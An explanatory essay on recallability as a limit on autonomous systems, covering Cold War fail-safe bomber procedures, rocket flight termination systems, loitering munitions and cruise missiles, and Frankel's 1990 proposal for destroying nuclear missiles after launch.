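# Recallability as a limit on autonomous systems: abort after launch, shutdown on command, and where both fail

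## What does it mean for a system to be recallable?

A system is recallable if people can call it back, divert it, disarm it or stop it after they have set it going. The classic example is the contrast between the nuclear bombers and ballistic missiles of the 1950s. A bomber crew could take off on the first warning of an attack, fly toward its target for hours, and turn round if the warning proved false. A ballistic missile burns its fuel in the first few minutes and then coasts along an arc that its speed and direction have already fixed, and the people who fired one had no way to call it back. Both weapons could carry a nuclear warhead to the same city, but people had much longer to correct a mistake if they had sent a bomber.

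The US Air Force built a war plan on that difference. It feared that a surprise attack would destroy its bombers on the ground, so it wanted them in the air on warning alone. The top-secret *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* of 10 March 1958, since published by the State Department, described a "Fail Safe" concept. Before take-off, crews received instructions to fly to a given point on the route and return home from there unless the "go" word arrived. In tests the word had reached 95% of the aircraft. The Chief of Staff expected that future warning radars would pick up false targets and that nobody would want to answer a false alarm with missiles "which could not be turned back", whereas bombers could take off at once. On 1 March he had told the commander of the bomber force, Strategic Air Command, to launch the alert aircraft this way automatically in a defence emergency.

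"Fail-safe" began as an engineer's term, and Berghofer's *Guarding the unthinkable* (2025) counts the memorandum among its first known uses in nuclear operations. The term now covers any safeguard that keeps a broken component from leading to the unauthorised, accidental or mistaken use of a nuclear weapon. Its 1958 meaning was narrower. In the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume III*, government historians write of procedures to recall the planes if the alarm proved false. "Recall" is a natural shorthand but not quite accurate, because the crews came back by themselves if they heard nothing.

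Under the Air Force's rule, with a radio link that reaches 95% of aircraft, the five in a hundred that miss the message go home, which weakens the attack. If the rule were reversed, so that crews continued unless they heard "stop", the same link would leave those five bombing a country over a false alarm. The difference comes from the default on silence, meaning what the designers have built a system to do when no signal arrives.

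### Forms of recall and the point of no return

Recall is any command after launch or activation that stops a system from completing its task. Different kinds of recall have different results. An order to return brings the system back intact but uses some time and fuel. Diversion sends it elsewhere, which helps only if that place is empty. Disarming makes the warhead inert, but the body of the weapon still comes down somewhere. Destruction, the usual job of the flight termination system on a test rocket, scatters debris under the flight path. Shutdown works for systems that are safe when idle, such as a program on a server, but is dangerous for an aircraft in mid-air. A recall that ends the task without bringing the system back is an abort. This is the only kind of recall possible for a ballistic missile in flight, and people still dispute whether nuclear missiles should carry the equipment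 for it.

A system can be recalled only until its point of no return, the moment after which no command can prevent the effect. For a missile without destruct equipment, that moment is the launch. For a bomber, it is the release of the bomb at the latest. For a program that makes payments, it is when the money leaves the account, and switching the program off afterward does not undo the payment.

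People can use only part of the time before the point of no return, because they do not try to stop a system until they have some reason to. The recall window is the time between the first sign that something is wrong and the point of no return. The US Congressional Research Service puts the flight time of a long-range missile from Russia to the United States at around 30 minutes. Even if the missile accepted a destruct command until impact, the recall window would be shorter than that.

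Bombers left more room to reverse a decision because crews could turn back, but most usually could not wait in the air while Washington decided. President Eisenhower wanted to know whether crews could circle for a while at their turning points to keep both options open. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 367th Meeting of the National Security Council* records the answer Deputy Defense Secretary Quarles gave at the end of May 1958. (By then officials had renamed the procedure "Positive Control".) He reported that the war plans already stretched each aircraft's range to the limit, so only a small percentage of the force had the fuel to wait, except in very favourable winds.

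### Recall and autonomy are different properties

A system is recallable if people can still stop it. This is a separate question from whether it is autonomous, which depends on who or what makes the choices. Legal definitions of autonomous weapons differ, but they commonly share the idea of a weapon that, once someone has activated it, picks and attacks targets without further human intervention. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) traces the problem to how such weapons are triggered. The surroundings set the weapon off, so its user does not know exactly what it will strike, or when, or where.

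People pick a ballistic missile's target and fire the missile, and they cannot stop it after that. A supervised drone may search an area, select a vehicle and prepare to attack it, but its operator can still call off the attack. The missile is hardly autonomous, yet it is the worse of the two if the worry is a mistake that nobody can undo.

Human involvement in an autonomous system is usually described as in, on or off the loop. With a human in the loop, the system performs a step and then waits for a person to act before it continues. With a human on the loop, it senses, decides and acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human off the loop, it acts and nobody is in a position to intervene. Recall matters most with a human on the loop, because a person in the loop can stop the system by doing nothing, and off the loop there is nobody to give the order. These labels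 describe a stage of an operation better than they describe a machine, since a missile has people in the loop until launch and off the loop immediately afterward.

Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, gives real cases in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper for the think tank Center for a New American Security. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, air defence systems from the 1980s, have automatic modes for raids too large for human operators to handle. In those modes they select and engage targets on their own, but operators can quickly take back control, which matters when friendly aircraft are nearby. Each system as a whole is therefore recallable, in the sense that operators can prevent its next shot. Whether anyone can stop an interceptor already in the air is a separate question, and the interceptor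 has its own point of no return.

Two other weapons in Work's history chose their targets without human supervision. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS, was a small flying weapon that could travel 70 miles, search 62 square miles and destroy whatever matched its library of approved targets. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high. A data link would have let operators step in, but it would have cost more and given an enemy something to attack. CAPTOR, which entered service in 1979, was a mine on the deep ocean floor that listened for submarines and released a torpedo at any it classed as hostile, with no further human oversight. Work judges the risk of a mistake extremely low because there were no civilian objects at that depth, the mine ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines knew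 where the minefields were. CAPTOR's location seems to have made up for the lack of recall that kept LOCAAS out of service.

### The steps of a recall

A red button is only one part of a recall. Six things have to go right.

1. *Someone notices the fault.* People under pressure miss things: Work attributes the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, which killed all 290 people aboard, to the mental overload of commanders on the USS *Vincennes*, who were dealing with aircraft and gunboats at once.
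2. *Someone with authority decides.* In a letter of October 1957, Strategic Air Command complained that it could take two hours to get a decision to launch its bombers "on a recall basis". That was a decision to send them, but a decision to stop them can wait in the same queue.
3. *The message arrives.* This is the step that the Air Force measured, for its "go" word.
4. *The system accepts the message as genuine.* A US president who orders a nuclear launch first proves his identity with secret codes. A recall order needs some such proof too, or an enemy could send the whole force home with a forgery. The stricter the check, though, the likelier it is to reject a real order that arrives garbled.
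5. *The system obeys.* Depending on the system, this comes down to a crew, a valve, an explosive charge or a piece of software. A machine that pursues a goal raises a further difficulty, since stopping may get in the way of the goal.
6. *The result of stopping is itself harmless.* Operators who override Aegis in the middle of a large raid take on the very job that the automatic mode exists to spare them.

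The last step is easy to overlook, and it caused trouble for the bombers. The Chief of Staff had promised a launch "without the slightest risk" if the alert proved false. Within weeks, the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Eisenhower and Herter* recounts, the Soviet Union had asked for a meeting of the UN Security Council on "urgent measures" to end the flights of nuclear-armed American aircraft toward its frontiers. Some of this protest may have been for show. But the Fail Safe concept had been public since November 1957, and Moscow could know the rule without trusting the crews to follow it. Washington still values the visibility of bombers. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) quotes a 2010 Pentagon review on using bombers, unlike land-based missiles, as a visible signal in a crisis. A launch that sends a signal can also cause alarm, and recalling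 the planes may not undo it.

Suppose each of the six steps succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others. (This 95% is made up for the example; the Air Force's 95% concerned one step and a different message.) The chance that all six succeed is 0.95^6, or about 74%, so more than one recall in four would fail even though each step fails only one time in twenty. For the whole chain to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to work about 99.1% of the time.

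Assuming that the steps fail independently is generous, because one attack can break several at once. An intruder in a command network might hide the problem from the people who are watching, block their message and corrupt the codes that prove it genuine. If every step averaged 95% over good days and bad, failures that clustered together could leave the overall figure higher than 74%, and as high as 95%. But they cluster on the bad days, when somebody wants a recall. If an attack cuts the chances of noticing, delivery and acceptance to 50% each and leaves the other three steps alone, the chance of a successful recall drops to about 11%.

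Backups lose value for the same reason. If two radios each work 95% of the time and fail independently, both will be out one time in 400. If they always fail together because the same jammer silences both, both will be out one time in 20, the same as with a single radio.

The Fail Safe rule cleverly removed the first four steps on this list. Crews would turn round without anyone having to spot the false alarm, decide to recall them, send a message or authenticate it. An attack now required a decision, a message and a check instead. This was possible because a bomber crew that receives no message can fly back to base.

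### The proposal

We test the idea that autonomy is acceptable as long as people can recall the system. The idea is attractive because applying it doesn't require knowing how a machine reaches its choices, which outsiders may be unable to inspect, and because recallability looks like something engineers can build and inspectors can check. It also fits the ordinary intuition that we can let a machine try things if we can stop it when it goes wrong.

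Work, writing for CNAS, reports that some participants in the debate on autonomous weapons already call for something close to recallability. They hold that meaningful human control requires the ability to deactivate a weapon at any step of an attack. Work thinks such a blanket rule is neither realistic nor desirable. His example is a bomb dispenser that steers itself over a group of vehicles and releases 40 small munitions, each of which finds and attacks a target within seconds. He argues that supervising them would take 40 operators, and that a rule requiring this might push commanders back to unguided weapons that kill more bystanders. The point about operators seems to me the weaker part of his argument, since one order on a shared channel could in principle stop all 40 munitions.

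Recall is impossible after the release because no operator can notice an error, decide and transmit a command within seconds. Before the release, an operator with a working link could still turn the dispenser away on its approach.

Boulanin and colleagues list deactivation and fail-safe mechanisms among the controls that an autonomous weapon may need, along with limits on the type of target, the area and duration of use, and the presence of civilians. They conclude that a combination is necessary, whereas the proposal relies on only one of these controls. The example of CAPTOR suggests that a weapon can sometimes do without recall if the other limits are tight enough, but it doesn't show whether recall can make up for loose limits.

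In ordinary speech, people "can" recall a system whether it stops three times in four or 999 times in 1,000, and whether it accepts commands until the last second or only until an hour before. A usable rule would have to state how reliably the recall works, up to what moment, and against what kind of interference.

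## How are rockets, missiles and drones stopped in flight?

The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), which applies to vehicles flown from US test ranges, sets out how reliably the stopping equipment must work, how fast it must act and for how much of the flight it must stay ready. Its purpose is narrower than recall in general, since it protects people on the ground from malfunctioning vehicles and does not address weapons fired by mistake. Still, few other stopping technologies have requirements this detailed or have been used for as long.

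### From tracking to destruction

In a commanded system, people on the ground decide to end the flight and send the order by radio. They first have to know where the vehicle is. Radar, satellite navigation or onboard instruments supply its position and speed, and telemetry, the readings the vehicle sends down, shows whether its parts are working. In a Federal Register notice (2025), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, lists tracking and telemetry as one of the two major parts of a flight safety system and the termination equipment as the other.

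A computer then predicts where the vehicle would come down if its engine stopped at that moment. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a rocket at height h that is climbing at speed v comes down after T = (v + √(v² + 2gh)) / g seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and lands at a distance of T times its horizontal speed. A hypothetical rocket 30 kilometres up, climbing at 1,000 metres a second and moving sideways just as fast, would land about 230 seconds later and 230 kilometres away. With the engine off, this predicted point stays where it is. If the engine keeps accelerating the rocket sideways at 20 metres per second squared, the point moves at about 4.6 kilometres a second.

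Before launch, safety staff draw destruct limits on that map, set back from the places they want to protect. The distance depends on how long it takes to stop the rocket. The Range Commanders Council counts every delay, including those in the tracking data, the displays, the officer's reaction, the transmitters and the equipment on board. Slow equipment can therefore restrict launches even if nothing goes wrong, because the range may have to forbid some flight paths or wait for more favorable winds.

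The safety officer's reaction time is a large part of the delay. Brian Hall of NASA told the journalist O'Callaghan, for a 2023 article in *Aerospace America*, that an operator typically needs three to five seconds to decide. In that time, the predicted impact point of the made-up rocket would move 14 to 23 kilometres. Hall's estimate fits the case of a Titan IV that lost control about 40 seconds after leaving Cape Canaveral on 12 August 1998. The range sent the destruct command at 45 seconds.

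The rocket's receiver must accept a valid "arm" order before it will act on "terminate", so a single stray signal cannot destroy a healthy rocket. On older receivers, each order is a combination of audio tones carried on a radio frequency that the launch range assigns. Because a tumbling rocket may point its antennas anywhere, the signal must be at least 12 decibels (about 16 times) stronger than the minimum for reliable operation across 95% of the directions around the rocket.

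How a flight is stopped depends on the vehicle. A solid-fuel motor cannot simply be turned off, so explosive charges split its casing, and it loses pressure and thrust. On a liquid-fuel rocket, the charges usually rupture the tanks and disperse the propellant, though an engine shutdown may be enough if the range can tolerate the rocket hitting the ground in one piece. A drone may need no explosives. Its control surfaces can move to a position that prevents gliding, so that it falls inside an area the range has cleared.

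Under the range standard, termination "shall be irrevocable" once initiated, so a mistaken abort means losing the whole vehicle. The ability to abort also ends before the flight does. Once a stage has reached orbit or can no longer come down on a protected area, the termination system may disarm its own charges, provided that two separate measurements, such as time of flight and acceleration, both indicate that the stage has reached that point.

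### The 0.999 requirement

The Range Commanders Council requires the equipment to have a predicted reliability of at least 0.999 at 95% confidence. Roughly, engineers must be 95% sure that it would fail no more than once in a thousand uses. To show this by test firings alone, they would need about 3,000 in a row without a failure, since 0.999 multiplied by itself 2,995 times is about 0.05. No one runs that many tests. Instead, the standard treats the requirement as met if the designers follow its rules, test the components and check the whole system before flight. The figure is therefore a well-supported prediction rather than an observed success rate.

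Most of the design rules concern duplication. If a vehicle carries two complete sets of equipment that fail independently, each needs to work only 96.8% of the time for at least one to work 99.9% of the time.

This arithmetic assumes that the two sets fail independently, so the council defines independence. Each set has its own battery, cables and connectors. Designers mount the sets as far apart as they can, on opposite sides of the vehicle if possible and in different orientations, so that one shock is less likely to break both. No single failure may disable the system, except the failure of a passive part such as an antenna or, sometimes, the explosive charge. The system must keep working when the vehicle's other systems fail, because that is when it will be needed. Its software may not contain undocumented features, and reviewers who did not write it must check it. Most ranges accept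 a delay of up to 250 milliseconds between the order and the action.

The 0.999 reliability figure covers only the equipment on the vehicle. The FAA's older Part 417 rules, in the copy on CustomsMobile, require the same reliability from the command system on the ground. If both were exactly 0.999 reliable and failed independently, an order would get through and take effect 99.8% of the time. These figures don't include the chance that the safety officer misreads the screen or freezes.

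The FAA does not require flight abort for every flight. Under its guidance, an operator can instead protect the public from a disaster by showing that the expected casualties from a failure are low enough without abort, or that the vehicle is reliable enough. A rocket flying over an empty stretch of ocean may therefore not need it. For flights of intermediate risk, the FAA's notice in the Federal Register distinguishes a "reduced reliability" class of safety system from the "highly reliable" class.

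### The record of commanded destruction

Between 1988 and November 1999, 427 launches from the Eastern Range in Florida led to 11 destruct commands, and 177 from the Western Range in California led to another 11. The National Academies Press study that gives these counts also reports that total failure of a termination system is extremely rare, and that many of the commands were superfluous because the vehicle exploded or broke up before the officer could react. The record is good but too short to confirm the 0.999 reliability. Even if all 22 commands worked, they would establish a reliability of only about 87% at the same level of confidence.

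Controllers have since destroyed several unarmed Minuteman III missiles in flight, the type that the United States keeps in its silos. CBS News reported that one left Vandenberg Air Force Base in California at 3:01 a.m. on 27 July 2011 for a target some 4,200 miles away near Kwajalein Atoll. Controllers detected a fault and destroyed it at 3:06. "Established parameters were exceeded and controllers sent destruct commands," the base's chief of safety said in its release, *Minuteman III destroyed during test launch*. The release puts the missile over the open ocean "northeast of Roi-Namur", an island in the atoll, but that describes most of the water between the island and California, and after five minutes the missile was probably much nearer to California.

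According to O'Callaghan's article, the missile headed east over land instead of west, and Burton Catledge, then a commander at Vandenberg, recalls that officials could not confirm whether anybody was where the debris fell. This contradicts the official account on the point that matters most for public safety. The official account dates from the day of the event and is probably more reliable about where the missile was, although the Air Force had an obvious interest in giving a reassuring answer.

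Flight controllers also cut short two later tests over the Pacific, both of Minuteman III missiles. Molenda's *Minuteman III Flight Test Terminated After Anomaly Detected* describes the first, on 31 July 2018. The second was on 1 November 2023. Space Launch Delta 30's *Minuteman III Test Provides Vital Data Before Termination* gives the time of destruction as 12:06 a.m. and leaves the cause to an investigation. Controllers destroyed that missile even though, as The War Zone's *Minuteman III Ballistic Missile Ordered To Destroy Itself During Test Launch* reported, a South Korean delegation had come to watch the test as a demonstration of American nuclear protection.

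The best-known failure dates from December 1956, when a Snark, an early jet-powered cruise missile, took off from Cape Canaveral on a test flight from which it was meant to return. By the usual account it strayed off course, the destruct command had no effect, and it disappeared in the direction of Brazil, where a farmer reportedly found the wreckage in the 1980s. The reason the command failed is much less certain than the fact that it did. Because the Snark had wings and enough fuel to cross an ocean, it could fly on for thousands of kilometres after a missed command. Today's standard requires the vehicle to report the signal strength at each receiver and the state of each battery throughout the flight, so the officer would at least know if a command was unlikely to work.

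People have also made the wrong call with working termination systems. On 15 February 1996 a Chinese Long March 3B veered off course at lift-off and crashed near a village. China reported six deaths, but independent reports suggest hundreds. The rocket had a termination system, but Wayne Eleazer, a retired US Air Force officer, told O'Callaghan that the Chinese chose not to use it for fear of hitting valuable buildings near the pad. In New Zealand on 25 May 2017, a safety officer made the opposite mistake, ending the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron after four minutes because contact had been lost. The company traced the loss to a programming error in ground equipment.

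### Handing the decision to the rocket

An autonomous flight termination system can end a rocket's flight without a command from the ground. Before launch, safety staff write the destruct limits and other rules and load them into a computer on the rocket. During the flight, the computer compares them with the rocket's position and speed, and fires the charges or cuts the engines if the rocket breaks a rule, flies erratically or starts to break up.

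The Range Commanders Council asks for at least two independent sources of tracking data, none of which may drop out for more than three seconds. Engineers must be able to run simulated flights through the computer, with the equipment in its final configuration, and check whether it would have ended them. Because two identical computers can have the same software error, the council also suggests a separate circuit that ends the flight if the processors stop working normally. An autonomous system may replace the commanded one only with specific approval for the mission, the vehicle and the range; otherwise it flies alongside the commanded system.

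Speed was one reason to adopt the onboard system. Hall says it decides "at the millisecond level", while a person takes three to five seconds. The computer also keeps working after the rocket passes over the horizon, out of reach of the antennas at the launch site, which opened up routes such as the one south from Cape Canaveral. The commercial need to launch more often may have mattered just as much. Catledge, who now runs a company that serves spaceports, says that crews often needed 72 hours to set up the ground equipment for a different rocket, and that SpaceX could hardly launch once or twice a week without the onboard system. A SpaceX Falcon 9 made the first flight from Cape Canaveral with the system in 2017. Wayne Monteith, the general who approved it, remembers it as "very tense".

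Launch ranges have the most practice at stopping machines, yet they now let some rockets fly without a person deciding whether to stop them. In the strict sense used here, a rocket that carries only an autonomous termination system is not recallable, because nobody can send it a command to stop after launch. Ranges still consider it safe enough to fly, and in some respects safer than a rocket with an officer standing by.

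Replacing the officer with a computer is a smaller change than it sounds. The officer was already applying limits that other people had set in advance, and only had to judge where the debris would land. Two instruments can determine this better than a person can. But if a working missile were headed for the wrong target and stayed within its corridor, the computer would not stop it. The mistake in that case is in the launch order, and correcting it takes someone who knows the order was wrong.

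An onboard decision can also come to nothing if the charges are too weak. SpaceX launched its first full Starship from Texas on 20 April 2023. The rocket lost steering and began to tumble, and its autonomous system issued the destruct command. The FAA, in a letter to the company on 7 September 2023, wrote that the vehicle broke up "after an unexpected delay", without saying how long. The usual figure comes from Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, who put it at about 40 seconds, as reported by Foust, in *Starship after the dust settles*. (Foust has controllers sending the command; the FAA's letter attributes it to the onboard system.)

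The 250-millisecond limit that most ranges accept covers only the time from the order to the termination action, while the 40 seconds also include the time the rocket took to break up. SpaceX said that all the detonators fired as expected, so the action may well have been on time. But the tanks stayed in one piece until the rocket fell into thicker air, which Musk thought had probably helped to break it up. The earlier steps of the recall (detecting the fault, deciding to stop and carrying out the order) had all worked, yet the stop still failed for most of a minute. Donald Edberg, who teaches launch vehicle design at Cal Poly Pomona, told O'Callaghan that people on the ground were saved only because the rocket was over the sea by then.

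Musk's remedy was a longer detonation cord, the explosive line that cuts the tanks open. The FAA accepted an investigation report with 63 corrective actions for the whole vehicle and launch pad, including more analysis and testing of the termination system. SpaceX said it had improved the system's reliability, according to SpaceNews. On the second flight, in November 2023, the upper stage shut down its engines and the onboard system triggered at 7:10:55 a.m. "per flight safety rules", in the FAA's words, quoted by MyRGV.

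On the seventh flight, in January 2025, a fire broke out and contact ended 8 minutes and 20 seconds after launch. CBS News reported that the onboard self-destruct system broke the ship apart three minutes later, after people on the ground had lost their view of it. The system worked, but burning debris rained down along the flight path, and somebody still had to keep people, ships and aircraft clear of it.

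### Weapons that operators can call off

Minuteman missiles on alert do not carry the kind of destruct system that ended the test flights. Operators can call off some conventional weapons after launch, usually over the same data link that steers the weapon.

Early Tomahawk cruise missiles flew a stored route that nobody could change after launch. The Block IV version, which entered US Navy service in 2004, has a two-way satellite link. Operators can send it to a stored alternative target or to new coordinates, and can make it circle while they decide. A Tomahawk cannot land, so an operator who calls off a strike has to divert the missile to an empty place within reach of its remaining fuel. The missile flies roughly 15 kilometres a minute and takes more than an hour to reach a target 1,000 kilometres away, so there may be plenty of time to divert it. Near the end of the flight, a new order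 must pass through the satellite and into the missile's guidance while the missile still has room to turn.

The British-French Storm Shadow has no such link, so the aircrew cannot redirect or destroy it after release. If its camera image does not match the stored picture of the target, the missile can fly to a crash point that the planners picked beforehand. Like autonomous termination, this onboard rule handles a fault the planners foresaw, but it does not let anyone call off the strike if a ceasefire begins while the missile is in the air.

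A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that can circle until its operator chooses a target. The operator of an American Switchblade 300 watches video from its camera and can order a "wave-off", which breaks off the attack and returns the munition to circling. This works even during the final dive, as long as the link holds and the munition has room to pull up. If it dives at 45 metres a second and the operator takes the same three to five seconds as a range safety officer to send the order, it will travel another 135 to 225 metres first. An operator who is already watching for bystanders may well be quicker. A wave-off seldom saves the munition itself, because the Switchblade can fly for only about a quarter of an hour and has no way to land. Some larger types can come down by parachute.

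A few interceptors can fly back and land. Anduril, an American arms company, presented the Roadrunner in December 2023 as a jet-powered interceptor that takes off and lands vertically. The company argues that defenders can launch it at the first sign of a threat, take a closer look and bring it back if there is nothing to shoot at. The Air Force's 1958 bomber plan followed the same reasoning on a much larger scale, and fuel limits the interceptor as it limited the bombers. In still air and with steady fuel use, an interceptor has to turn back before it has burned half its fuel. Its operator may be able to call off the attack well after that, until moments before impact, but it will then be too late for the interceptor to return, and it will come down wherever its fuel runs out.

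A drone with an autopilot on a US test range needs a termination system that works without its ordinary control link, takes priority over that link and cannot be overridden through it. A wave-off, the command to call off a loitering munition's attack, normally depends on the control link alone. If an enemy jams that link, the operator can no longer see the munition's video, steer it or call off the attack.

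## Why can nuclear missiles not be recalled?

Range officers can destroy a Minuteman III during a test flight, but nobody can stop one launched with a nuclear warhead. The US military has kept destruct equipment off its armed missiles for fear that an enemy would learn to trigger it.

The United States has nevertheless promised to try to stop a stray weapon. The 1971 Accidents Agreement with the Soviet Union, formally the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (U.S. Department of State, 1971), covers accidental, unauthorised or otherwise unexplained incidents that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. Each government must notify the other at once, and the weapon's owner must "make every effort" to render it harmless or destroy it before it causes damage. In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch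 Destruction*, the physicist Sherman Frankel (1990) found it remarkable that the United States had signed this agreement and then built nothing to carry it out. He searched the archives of the Air Force and its contractors for an official study of postlaunch destruction and found none.

The wording is too weak to support Frankel's argument. Article 2 requires an effort once something has gone wrong, and Article 1 lets each side improve its safeguards "as it deems necessary". A government with no destruct equipment could say it was making every effort with what it had. The agreement also may not cover a launch that a president properly orders because of a false alarm.

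### Frankel's design

Frankel cites a 1979 article on launching Minuteman missiles under attack, in which Richard Garwin, another physicist, discussed destroying missiles in flight. Frankel worked out how such a system might operate. He called it a "destructive action link", after the permissive action link, a coded lock that keeps the people who hold a nuclear weapon from using it without permission. The lock works before launch, while Frankel's link could destroy a missile that had been launched despite its lock or had never had one. In 1990, the thousands of nuclear weapons on US Navy vessels had no such locks.

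The owner first has to learn that one of its missiles has been launched. Frankel proposed radar or other sensors at the missile fields, backed up by the early-warning satellites that look for the infrared glow of rocket exhaust. American satellites could already detect American launches as well as Soviet ones. A cruise missile gives off too little heat for satellites to detect, so it would carry a small transmitter to signal its launch. The signal would come after a delay so that it did not reveal the position of the ship or submarine that fired the missile.

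A control centre then has to establish whether anyone with authority ordered the launch. Frankel gave the destruct decision to the president and the national command, arguing that only the people who can order a launch can say which launches are unauthorised. If they pass launch authority down the chain of command in a crisis, destruct authority goes with it. At any level without launch authority, different people must run the launch and destruct systems, so a crew that fired without orders would not control the codes for stopping the missile.

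The order travels as a coded radio signal. By the time anyone has decided to send it, the missile is probably below the horizon, so satellites have to relay the signal. Frankel estimated that two or three satellites in geosynchronous orbit, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator, would cover most flight paths. Lower satellites over the poles might have to fill the gaps.

Frankel proposed keeping the option of breaking up the rocket while its engines burn, as test ranges do, but he thought that detecting a launch, checking it and deciding to abort could easily take longer than the engines run. His main plan was to destroy the warhead in midcourse, as it coasts through space inside its re-entry vehicle, the shell that protects it on the way down. This gives people more time and keeps the explosion far from the ground. By then, however, the missile has already appeared on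 the target country's radar, and the leaders there may be deciding whether to fire back.

For that reason, Frankel rejected relying solely on the simplest remedy, a signal that quietly disarms the warhead. The target country would still see an intact object heading for one of its cities, with only the sender's word that it was disarmed. He wanted the other side to be able to observe the destruction, and a hotline message to give the missile's position and trajectory so that they knew where to look. A conventional charge could break up the re-entry vehicle in view of the other side's radar, but a dishonest owner could stage an explosion that left the warhead intact and on course.

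Frankel's most convincing proof that a weapon had been destroyed was to detonate the warhead itself in space, at very low yield. X-ray detectors on satellites would pick up the flash, leaving no doubt. Frankel did not discuss the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which forbids nuclear explosions in space. A government trying to stop an accidental attack might well ignore the treaty, though it would have trouble defending the plan in peacetime. Leaders who already feared an attack might also mistake the flash for the start of one.

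Cruise missiles would be easier to recall because their onboard computers can steer them for the whole flight. A message could make one disarm, turn toward an ocean or the North Pole, climb to where radar can detect it and switch on a beacon.

### The code and the transmitter

Each missile would store a random 32-bit number as its destruct code, and the control centre would keep a copy. Because the codes are random, an eavesdropper who picks up one learns nothing about the next. A computer could broadcast all 2^32 possible codes, about 4.3 billion, within seconds, so the receiver must stop listening after a limited number of tries. If it allows 100, an enemy's chance of hitting the right code is 100 / 4,294,967,296, or about 2 in 100 million. Against 400 missiles, each with its own code and its own 100 tries, the chance of destroying at least one would still be about 1 in 107,000.

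If the receiver allows only a limited number of tries, someone who wanted a stray missile to arrive could send wrong codes until the receiver stopped accepting the right one. They would first have to know when the receiver listens and on what frequency, and Frankel proposes keeping both secret and changing them periodically.

The codes would change too, in case a spy had copied one, and the missile field would have to send each new code to the control centre over lines that an enemy might tap. Frankel's solution was a one-time pad, in which the two ends share a second random number, the key, and use it only once. The sender compares code and key bit by bit, writing 1 where they match and 0 where they differ. With the code 011010 and the key 110110, the sender gets 010011 and transmits it. The centre compares 010011 with its copy of the key in the same way and recovers 011010. Anyone who intercepts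 010011 can only guess the code, however fast their computer, because every six-bit code would produce 010011 with some key. The system's weak point is the people who make, deliver and guard the keys.

Reaching the missile takes surprisingly little power. Frankel supposed that a satellite might have to send 50 different codes six times each, which comes to 50 × 32 × 6 = 9,600 bits. He allowed ten minutes for this but left the transmitter silent for nine-tenths of them, so the bits go out in 60 seconds, at 160 a second. A signal that slow needs only a narrow band of frequencies, and a narrow band lets in little noise. The noise power N in the receiver is

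N = kTB = 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 160 ≈ 6.6 × 10^-19 watts,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the receiver's noise temperature in kelvins and B is the bandwidth in hertz. Frankel asked for a signal 100 times as strong as the noise, a factor of ten for clear reception and another ten for losses. The satellite must then transmit

P = 100N × 4πR² / (Gσ).

R is the distance to the missile, which he took as 42,000 kilometres. G measures how tightly the satellite's dish concentrates the beam, and is 158 for a dish 40 centimetres across. σ is the effective area of the missile's antenna, about 8 square centimetres at a wavelength of 10 centimetres. With these values, the satellite needs to transmit at about 12 watts. Sending 400 codes instead of 50 in the same time would take eight times as much power, about 93 watts, which a satellite could still supply.

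The calculation assumes that nobody is jamming the signal. A signal this faint would be easy to jam, but after an accidental launch the country best placed to jam it is the missile's target, which wants the signal to get through.

### The disable code

Stealing a code is more promising than guessing it. A spy at one missile field could reach the codes for only a small part of the force, while a spy at the national command centre might reach a great many. Frankel therefore proposed storing the codes at separate sites, or splitting each code so that no single site held all of it. Splitting makes a code harder to steal but also harder to use. If two sites must each supply half and each is reachable 95% of the time, the full code is available about 90% of the time. With three sites, any two of which are enough, availability rises to 99.3% and a thief still has to rob two of them. (Both figures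 assume that the sites fail independently.)

McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, told Frankel that a president would want to hear that there was no risk at all. No system of codes can guarantee that, so Frankel added a second command, a "disable code" that permanently turns off the destruct circuit. The circuit would stay on in peacetime and in a crisis. Once the president had irrevocably decided on war, the control centre could send the disable code before or after the launch order. The missile would then not respond to any destruct command, genuine or stolen.

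The disable code addresses the military's fear by removing the option of recall whenever a president means to launch. Nobody can guarantee that the destruct codes will stay secret, so the missile is left as unstoppable as today's. A conspirator who stole the disable code could also use it to stop the owner from destroying an unauthorised missile. Frankel suggested keeping it high in the chain of command, even when launch codes had been passed further down, so that central command could still destroy a weapon fired through a misunderstanding.

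How much this concession matters depends on the kind of mistake. *Choices For U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (Mosher, 2004), a briefing on work at RAND, a US research institute, distinguishes between launches by a rogue commander or terrorist, launches caused by a malfunction or training accident, and deliberate launches based on false information. Frankel's system would suit the first two kinds, because in neither case would the president have sent the disable code.

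A deliberate launch on a false alarm is a much harder case. Frankel would leave the destruct circuit active after a launch on warning, which would give leaders about 20 minutes, while the missiles were in flight, to find out whether the attack was real. But if it was real, an enemy with stolen codes would have the same 20 minutes to destroy the retaliating missiles. Before knowing whether the attack was real, the president would have to choose between keeping the missiles recallable and protecting them from the enemy.

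Existing safeguards may also do the least to prevent this mistake. In a 2024 letter to the Arms Control Association's journal, Matthew Costlow described how the US military searches for ways that someone might launch a missile without authority, and how its software rules make a launch far easier to block than to start. In *The Author Responds*, von Hippel (2024) replied that he was concerned instead about a president authorising a launch by mistake, with less than ten minutes to decide and under pressure from commanders who believe the warning.

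### The fear of a stolen code

Strategic Air Command, which ran the land-based missiles and bombers, rejected the idea of destroying missiles in flight long before Frankel wrote. General Thomas Power, one of its early commanders, objected that a recall or self-destruct mechanism would create "a fail-disable potential" that agents with inside knowledge could use to turn the weapon into a dud. *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024) takes this account from Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control*. According to Schlosser, the command feared that the Soviets might find a way to detonate all its missiles in mid-flight.

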